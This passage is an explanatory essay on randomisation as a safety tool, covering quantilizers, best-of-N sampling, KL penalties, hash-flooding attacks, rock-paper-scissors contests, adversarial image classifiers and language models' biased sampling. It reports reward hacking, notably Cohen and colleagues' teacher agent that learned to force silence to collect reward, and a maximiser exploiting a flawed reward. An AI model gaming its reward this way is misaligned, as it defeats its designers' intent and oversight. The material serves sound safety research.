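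Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, with utilities spaced evenly between 0 and 100, and one of them has a hidden cost of 1,000. The base distribution's expected cost is 1. Here is how several rules do if the flaw is in the worst possible place:

| Rule | Average utility | Expected hidden cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the top action | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |
| Draw from the top 10 (q = 0.01) | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
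| Draw from the top 100 (q = 0.1) | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| Draw from the top 141 (q = 0.141) | 93 | 7.1 | 85.9 |
| Draw from all 1,000 (q = 1) | 50 | 1 | 49 |

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer has a 1 in 10 chance of drawing the flawed action. This makes it far safer than maximising, but its guarantee is still worse than plain imitation's. The best q here is about 0.14. If the hidden cost were a hundredth as large, the best q would be about 0.014, so choosing q well requires some idea of how much hidden cost the base distribution has.

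The random draw is essential because the flaw could be in any single action. A rule that always took the fiftieth-best action would therefore be no safer than a maximiser in the worst case. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, makes the same point about methods that maximise a weighted sum of utility and resemblance to human behaviour. These methods can still settle on a single action, and then nothing limits the loss.

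### Subtracting the expected cost

The last column of the table is a maximin calculation in which the unknown state is the location of the flaw. A Bayesian would put a prior on the location, subtract each action's expected hidden cost from its utility and take the action with the highest result. If the flaw is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 actions, each action's expected cost is 1, so the Bayesian takes the top action, for a net value of about 99. Drawing from the top 100 is worth 94 under the same prior, so quantilizing loses 5 units and brings no benefit if the hidden cost is unrelated to utility.

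The least favourable prior makes the flaw more likely in actions with higher utility. The top action has a 1.4% chance of being flawed, and the chance falls by 0.01 percentage points with each step down the ranking until it reaches almost zero at the 141st. Each of those 141 actions is worth 85.9 after subtracting its expected loss, so a Bayesian with this prior could pick any of them without randomising.

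The two priors give the top action a 0.1% and a 1.4% chance of being flawed, and few designers could say which is closer to the truth. They may still have reason to expect high utility and hidden harm to go together. In another of MIRI's examples, a system built to reduce cancer could score well by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. A quantilizer suits designers who suspect such a connection but can't say how strong it is or which actions it affects.

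### Hidden benefits

The guarantee covers only costs. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden cost of 1,000, so the average is zero. If the actions with the highest utility are all in the harmful half, a quantilizer loses 1,000 every time, while imitating people would lose nothing on average. Taylor acknowledged that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

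Carey worked out which rule has the best guarantee under different assumptions about the part of the designers' wishes that the utility function omits. A quantilizer is best if the omitted part can be arbitrarily bad but there is a limit to how good it can be. In the reverse case, either maximising or imitating gives the best guarantee, and nothing in between does as well. If there is no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. In *When to use quantilization*, a forum post from the same year, Carey suggests that a fully general, autonomous system would face the last case, since its actions could do enormous good or harm. Narrower tasks might meet Taylor's assumption.

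### Repeated choices

The factor 1/q compounds if the agent quantilizes each decision separately. With q = 0.1 and ten decisions, the agent can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. In one of Taylor's examples, a program buys or sells a share every minute, and the base distribution gives each option a probability of 1/2. Another computer records a million of these decisions as ones and zeros, then runs the file as a program. By doubling the probability of one option each minute, from 1/2 to 1, the trading program can write any program that fits in the file, including a hostile AI.

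The agent could instead quantilize once, over complete policies. This keeps the overall factor at 1/q but leaves little room for improving each decision. If the overall factor is 100 and the agent spreads it evenly over ten decisions, it can make an action only about 1.58 times as likely at each one, which means drawing from the top 63% of actions.

Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) makes an intermediate assumption, that the hidden cost is a sum of separate costs, one for each step. For problems with finitely many states, an algorithm can then find the best policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than maximising. The trading program violates this assumption because the harm comes from the pattern of trades, not from any single trade.

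Operators also have an incentive to lower q, because doing so raises average utility and the hidden harm, by definition, does not appear in the score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result about capability. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect reward causes a catastrophe unless the designers supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want. An agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can do better than the status quo with the same imperfect reward. To keep an agent within that range, designers have to give up some of the measured score.

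### Tests in simple environments

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested a quantilizing agent in a small grid world. Up to four good tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. A standard learning program spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent observed about as much reward and received far more true reward, though its results varied more. This kind of problem suits a quantilizer because the flaw affects only one of several high-scoring options.

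Carey used three harder tasks with human demonstrations as the base distribution. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but its reward measured only how far it leaned, so a maximiser leaned over and fell. Quantilizers beat the maximiser at all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitating the demonstrations at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball, although pinball was the only task for which the theory provided a guarantee. The programs had only a sample of demonstrations and copied them imperfectly, which may be why the results didn't match the theory.

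LessWrong's topic page *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. According to a comment in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, how to train one is an open problem.

### Choosing the best of N answers

*Best-of-N* sampling, a common way to improve a language model's answers, comes close to quantilizing without any training. The model writes N answers, a second model called a *reward model* scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The chance that a given answer appears among N draws is at most N times its chance in one draw, so best-of-N is subject to the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

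In the example with 1,000 actions, best-of-100 has an average utility of 99.0 and a worst expected hidden cost of 95, compared with 99.5 and 100 for the quantilizer with q = 0.01. So choosing N poses the same problem as choosing q. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N can be optimal with an ideal N, under strict conditions on how often the model produces good answers, but that it exploits the reward model's errors when N is large. The paper's own method accepts or rejects sampled answers with probabilities that allow for these errors, and its performance does not get worse as N grows.

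A more Bayesian remedy is to estimate where the reward model is likely to be wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the score of each answer that is unusual for the model, then picks the answer with the highest adjusted score, without a further random draw. This works if the reward model's errors are concentrated in unusual answers, but a familiar-looking answer with an inflated score would escape the penalty. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares selecting outputs with retraining a model and with rewriting its prompts. It shows in a small exact example that where a scoring error occurs affects which behaviour each method favours.

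### Penalties for departing from a reference model

Developers who train a language model on a reward often add a penalty for departing from a reference model. They usually measure this departure in nats, using the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the natural logarithm of the new model's probability for an output divided by the reference model's.

This penalty can also limit how much more likely any answer becomes, as a quantilizer does. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces an answer's reward with its rank, the share of the reference model's answers that it beats. If the penalty has weight β, the ideal trained model multiplies the probability of an answer with rank r by about e^((r−1)/β)/β. With β = 0.01, only the top 5% of answers become more likely, and none becomes more than about 100 times as likely. With β = 0.001, only the top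 1% become more likely, and the limit is about 1,000 times. The limit depends on using ranks, since a large enough error in an ordinary reward could outweigh the penalty.

A limit on the average logarithm of the ratios is looser than a cap on every ratio. With a limit of 10 nats, a model can always do something that the reference model does once in 22,026 cases, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise its probability to at most 0.45%. A limit on *total variation*, the total probability moved from some actions to others, can be worse. If that limit is 10%, an agent can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to about 10%.

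In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested KL budgets on an agent that played a teacher in a written conversation. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference. Because an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, the agent learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing back. It used most of its KL budget to establish the silence. Staying silent then added almost no KL divergence, because Mixtral continues whatever pattern it sees.

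Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared transcripts and judged the untrained reference model better than the agent in 84.7% of comparisons with a budget of 10 nats and in 88.7% with 20 nats. These figures come from a handful of training runs and one automated judge, but they show that a fairly tight budget did not prevent the bad strategy.

Cohen and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that the reference model imitates people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator cannot rule out that people would do something simple, even if they never would, so it gives that behaviour some probability. A reward-seeking agent can then amplify that probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian imitator has this weakness no matter how much human data it has seen.

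The same weakness affects a quantilizer whose base distribution is a learned imitation, because the factor 1/q then applies to the imitator's mistakes. If the imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 22,000 to an action no person would take, a quantilizer with q = 0.0001 could take that action 45% of the time. One critic argues that a quantilizer performs about as well as a maximiser restricted to plans it can describe in log₂(1/q) bits. The critic considers quantilizers a failure because people at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output, and were not satisfied. The comparison assumes that the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, which is true of a Bayesian imitator with a simplicity prior but not necessarily of human behaviour.

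Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of models of human behaviour that fit the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the agent asks a person for help. As long as the true model is in the set, no action gets more probability than people would give it. A quantilizer or a KL budget based on this imitator would then keep its guarantee relative to the people themselves. Nobody has tested this, because the imitator requires an infeasible amount of computation.

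### Setting the cap from data

A developer who can detect violations does not have to guess q. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a policy known to be safe and a more ambitious, untested one. The user states how often the system may violate some constraint. The method then caps how much more likely any action can be than it was under the safe policy, and draws actions at random to stay within the cap.

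Suppose the safe policy violates the constraint 1% of the time and the user tolerates 5%. The quantilizer's argument alone justifies a cap of 5. Prinster and colleagues weight each recorded action by how much more or less often the new policy would choose it than the safe policy would, to estimate how often the new policy would violate the constraint. If violations mostly came from actions that the new policy avoids, the cap can be much higher. The search starts with cautious settings and moves towards bolder ones, allowing for the limited data.

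They tested the approach on medical question answering, on active learning (in which a program chooses which data to collect) and on the design of biological molecules. In the last task, a moderate limit improved the results, because the program wasted fewer trials on infeasible molecules. But the method needs a record of violations. If the designers have not thought of a harm, or it is too rare to appear in the data, they are left with the factor 1/q.

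*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses randomness for a different purpose, which is to let an agent discover good strategies without experimenting on its own. The agent has a Bayesian prior that allows for rewards far below any it normally receives, so untried actions look risky. If its estimate of future reward falls too low, it hands control to a trusted mentor, such as a human operator. It also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often.

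## What happens when real systems randomise

A quantilizer guards against a flaw that no opponent introduced. Network attackers and opponents in games, however, search for weaknesses, and researchers have measured how much randomising helps against them.

### Hash tables under attack

Programs often store data in a *hash table*, which spreads items over many buckets. A *hash function* turns each item, such as a name or a network address, into a bucket number. If the items spread evenly, the program can find any of them almost immediately. But if they all land in one bucket, it has to compare each new item with all the earlier ones. For 90,000 items, that is about 4 billion comparisons.

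This practically never happens by chance. But an attacker who knows the hash function can work out in advance a long list of items that share a bucket. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, tried this on their own copies of several widely used programs, including the programming language Perl, Bro, which watches a network for intruders, and Squid, which stores copies of web pages.

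| Program and input | Harmless input | Hostile input |
|---|---|---|
| Perl 5.6.1, 90,000 strings | under 2 seconds | 6,506 seconds |
| Perl 5.8.0, 90,000 strings | under 2 seconds | 6,838 seconds |
| Bro, about 65,000 packets | 0.86 minutes | 44.5 minutes |
| Squid, 143,000 web addresses | 10.55 minutes | 14.57 minutes |

In a live test, hostile packets sent at a rate a dial-up modem could handle made Bro miss 71% of its traffic. An intruder could use such an attack to hide a second one.

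Each list of strings was hostile to one version of Perl and harmless to the other, because the two versions used different hash functions. A list that took one version almost two hours to process took the other less than two seconds. An input is therefore bad only for a particular function, so a program can be protected by choosing its function at random and keeping the choice secret.

*Universal hashing*, which dates from 1979, does this with a guarantee. The program draws a secret key when it starts, and the key selects one function from a large family. For any two items, the chance that the selected function puts them together is at most some small number ε. With n items, the expected number of pairs that share a bucket is then at most

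ε × n(n − 1)/2.

If ε is 1 in 90,000, this comes to about 45,000 pairs for 90,000 items, instead of 4 billion. As in Aaronson's string problem, the average is over the program's random draws, and the bound holds for the worst input.

The protection causes only a modest slowdown. When the data did not fit in the processor's fast memory, one of Crosby and Wallach's universal functions handled 33 megabytes a second, compared with 50 for the crudest function they tested.

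The guarantee covers only items that the attacker chooses without knowing the key. Anyone who obtained the key could compute a hostile list again. An attacker who can time the program's responses may also learn something about the key, just as traffic through Woodruff and Zhou's network monitor gradually comes to depend on its random signs.

A program can also be unpredictable without random draws. Squid, for example, normally mixed a running counter into each item before hashing it, and an outsider could not easily guess the counter's value. However, Crosby and Wallach found that they could make Squid leave the counter out.

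Some deterministic remedies work too. Balanced trees store the same data with a guaranteed limit on the time per item, although they are usually slower than a hash table that works well. One server for internet names stops searching a bucket after checking 100 items. *Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, a guide for programmers, lists quicksort among other vulnerable algorithms and first suggests choosing algorithms with a good worst case. A cleverer fixed rule for quicksort is not enough, because if the program always splits the list at the median of three particular items, an attacker can still slow it down with a type of list known as a "median-of-three killer".

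These attacks support Aaronson and Steinhardt's view that worst-case inputs deserve attention. The attacker needed far less than Yudkowsky's "adversarial superintelligence": the program's source code and about an hour of computing time were enough. The programmers had chosen hash functions that were fast on typical data, which left their programs exposed. But Yudkowsky had always allowed for real opponents, and he was right that a good pseudorandom generator is enough. Crosby and Wallach's own software takes a short seed from the operating system and stretches it with a standard cipher.

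### Programming contests

The perfect defence in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each move with probability one third. Billings (1999, *RoShamBo Programming Competition*) barred this strategy from the first international contest for rock-paper-scissors programs. He told entrants that they shouldn't want to enter it anyway, because it was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack". The programs played each other and a set of simple "dummy bots" that Billings included as standard opponents.

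Suppose six opponents each play 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and one of them always plays rock. A program that spots this wins almost all of its rounds against that opponent. Even if it loses to each of the other five by 100 rounds, it finishes about 500 ahead overall. A player that chooses uniformly at random averages zero against every opponent, including the one that always plays rock.

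RPS Contest, a later online competition, used matches of 1,000 rounds. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, a random player generally wins about half its matches and ranks near the middle, while the top programs win 80% to 90% of theirs. Over 1,000 rounds, luck typically leaves the random player about 26 rounds ahead or behind, so about half its matches are narrow wins.

The winner in 1999 was Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder, which came third the following year, according to the International Computer Games Association. *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* describes how it worked. The program predicted the opponent's next move from past moves, but it also allowed for the possibility that the opponent was predicting its moves or expected to be predicted. It tracked which of these levels of second-guessing had been most successful and followed that one.

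Entrants still had a use for randomness. Jason Hutchens, whose program came third in 1999, wrote in the discussion before the contest that a good predictor falls back towards random play when it can't find a pattern. A more recent program, printed in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), does something similar. A language model wrote it, and it had the best average result against a pool of opponents. It combines many pattern detectors and makes a random move at certain points, such as when its predictions are tied.

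The contest also showed that random play is a perfect defence only if the opponent cannot predict the draws. The random player took its moves from a standard pseudorandom generator. Tim Dierks wrote a program called Nostradamus that worked out the generator's internal state, predicted each move and scored 100% against the random player. Billings congratulated him and kept the program out of the official event. Nine years later, Yudkowsky described an imagined opponent of this kind, one who holds a copy of the random string.

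A secret seed and a generator designed to resist prediction would have stopped Nostradamus, but not another forbidden entry, which reportedly split the running tournament into three copies, played a different move in each, and shut down the copies in which it didn't win. Even a quantum source of randomness would have been useless against this entry, because it was in practice an all-seeing adversary.

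The rankings support Kadane and Larkey's advice to predict the opponent and play the best reply, because many opponents were predictable. But the rankings depend on who enters. In a contest among programs that all predict better than yours, a middle ranking would be a good result. Billings also ran a second format that repeatedly removed the lowest finishers, so exploiting weak programs would matter less as the contest went on.

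### Image classifiers

An *image classifier* is a program that labels pictures. Attackers can often make it give the wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. A classifier that picks one of several models at random for each picture might be harder to fool, because a change that works against one model may fail against another.

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues treated this as a zero-sum game between the classifier and the attacker. They proved that the game has no equilibrium if both sides are deterministic, and that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one of the kind they considered. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small pictures, their randomised classifier labelled 55% correctly under attack, compared with 42% for a single model trained to resist attacks.

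However, Gnecco Heredia and co-authors proved in 2023 that some deterministic classifier outside the original family does at least as well as the mixture. A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose 60% of the pictures show cats and 40% show dogs. Two models label every unaltered picture correctly, and an attacker can alter any picture to fool either model, but not both at once. The attacker knows the method but not the result of any draw:

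| Method | Errors on cats | Errors on dogs | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Choose a model by coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Answer "cat" if either model does | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Answer "dog" if either model does | 100% | 0% | 60% |

The coin beats both original models. But the rule in the third row, which is deterministic and combines the two models, beats the coin.

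The argument works for any randomised classifier with two labels. Let h(x) be the probability that it answers "cat" for picture x. The attacker replaces a picture of a cat with the altered version for which h is lowest. Call this lowest value m, so the chance of an error is 1 − m. A deterministic rule could instead answer "cat" whenever h(x) is greater than some threshold t. The attacker can defeat this rule on the same picture if m is no greater than t. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this happens with probability 1 − m, which is also the randomised classifier's chance of error. A similar calculation works for dogs. The randomised classifier's error rate is therefore the average of the threshold rules' error rates, so at least one fixed threshold does no worse.

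This is the Bayesian averaging argument, and it works here even though the attacker knows the threshold t. The same alteration is worst for every threshold, so knowing t doesn't help the attacker choose one.

To use such a rule, a program has to know h(x), which may depend on a very large number of possible draws. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes making a limited number of draws in advance, keeping them fixed, and taking a majority vote among the resulting labels. With high probability, this deterministic classifier's error rate under attack is closely related to that of the randomised one. The number of draws needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of alterations available to the attacker. Doctors or judges who rely on a classifier may also prefer this method, since it always gives the same picture the same label.

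Averaging several models' scores can produce a deterministic classifier that is easier to fool than any of the models alone. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) constructs an example of this, and also proves that a random choice among several models is never easier to fool than the worst of them. This guarantee holds because the attacker must pick one alteration for all the models, and that alteration can do no more damage to any model than one designed for that model alone.

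Randomness can also make a classifier look stronger than it is. Attack programs usually search for a harmful alteration by making small changes and observing how the classifier's scores respond. If the scores vary at random, a simple search may miss harmful alterations that exist. An attacker can overcome this by averaging the response over many draws, and several early randomised defences failed once attackers did so. The 55% that Pinot and colleagues measured is therefore an upper limit on their classifier's accuracy against a perfect attacker.

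For classifiers, then, the evidence supports the worst-case side when designers must choose from a fixed family of models, but it supports the derandomisers once designers can use models outside that family. Similarly, tossing a coin helped the forecasters only while they had to answer "up" or "down" and could not state a probability.

### Language models flipping coins

Language models can be bad at making random choices on request, even though they write by repeatedly drawing the next word, or part of a word, from a probability distribution. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, using a separate conversation for each answer. When asked for "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" almost every time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked for 45%, answered "1" in 2 of 100 conversations. Raising its *temperature*,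 a setting that makes its draws more varied, to the maximum had almost no effect.

Explicit instructions can make a model less random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested a model on two answers that should have occurred 70% and 30% of the time, or at odds of about 2.3 to 1. The odds in favour of the model's preferred answer were about 665 to 1 without explicit instructions and about 2.5 million to 1 with them. When asked to flip a coin, the model answered heads in 85% of 200 attempts.

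Part of the cause is the training that turns a *base model*, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. The paper *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 pairs of models before and after such training, and in every pair the trained model picked numbers less evenly. The problem persists in newer models. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) set 448 tasks that each required 100 independent draws from a known distribution. A model passed a task unless a statistical test clearly rejected its draws. No model passed as many as 40% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%, both fewer than a much smaller open model.

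West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, measured what this predictability costs in games. Their opponent was almost exactly the adversary of the worst-case proofs. It knew the model's probabilities and chose whichever reply was most likely to win the round. Here are the results for versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, as the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

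| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Base model trained on example answers | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Meta's own assistant version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The assistant versions became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. This result supports the worst-case side, because each step away from even play measurably hurt their results against this opponent.

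Many opponents are far weaker, and the Bayesian approach of predicting the opponent works well against them. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), four models played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than the 411 people who had played the same programs, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. The smaller GPT OSS 120B did worse as games went on. Both people and models had less success against programs that also looked for patterns, and none could exploit the most complex of the programs with fixed habits.

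*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) separates the decision to randomise from the ability to do it. Weaker models behaved deterministically whatever the instructions. Stronger models randomised more when told that uniform random play was the equilibrium, but stopped randomising and looked for patterns when they faced weaker opponents. Judging by how the contests turned out, looking for patterns is often the right choice against such opponents.

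### Giving the models a coin

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six models a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. In one variant, the prizes in dollars for Row and Column were:

| | Column goes left | Column goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Row goes top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Row goes bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In equilibrium, Row goes top half the time, which makes left and right equally good for Column. Column goes left only one time in eight, to offset Row's $80 prize. A smaller prize would change Column's probabilities but not Row's.

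When the models reasoned before answering, they chose top as Row between 95% and 99.7% of the time. In an earlier experiment, people chose it 96% of the time. If Row chooses top in 95% of games, a Column player who always chooses right earns an average of $19.50, compared with $15 in equilibrium.

Ignorance of the theory was not the whole problem. Foster read a sample of the models' replies, including 16 from Google's Gemma 4. In all 16, the model calculated the equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single move. In one, it noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". Yang and Zhang saw the same thing in their own version of the game.

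Like the goalkeeper in equilibrium, a model loses nothing by settling on one move unless its opponent can learn which move it favours. But the models' habits were easy to learn. When the two matching prizes were equal, Gemma 4 as Row gave 1,440 replies and chose the first-listed option every time.

Showing the models their own past choices did not make their later choices random. When asked for a 50–50 mixture over ten decisions, Gemma 4 chose each option exactly five times in all 48 sequences. A fair coin would split evenly in about 12 of the 48. Five of the six models switched options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so an opponent could usually win by expecting a switch.

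Foster then let the models request random numbers between 0 and 1. In one task, the instructions stated the probabilities and the model only had to follow them. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated and actual frequencies, and how often each model used the tool in the game when Row's top prize was raised:

| Model | Gap without the tool | Gap with the tool | Use of the tool in the game |
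|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | Nearly always |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% (at the highest prize) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% |

The remaining gaps are about as large as chance alone would produce, so the tool lets the models follow stated probabilities. But even with the tool available, an opponent who had seen half of a model's choices could earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the models. Gemma 4, Gemini and Qwen often didn't use the tool when it mattered. Nemotron did, but as Column it still chose left at a rate far from the correct one. Against Haiku and Luna, Foster could not distinguish the opponent's gain from zero.

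These gains were calculated from choices recorded in one-off games with imaginary prizes. A live opponent might learn less, or more. Many companies may also give the same model similar instructions, and an opponent who has studied one copy can then use what they learned against the others. Foster recommends supplying the probabilities along with the random numbers wherever the right mixture is known.
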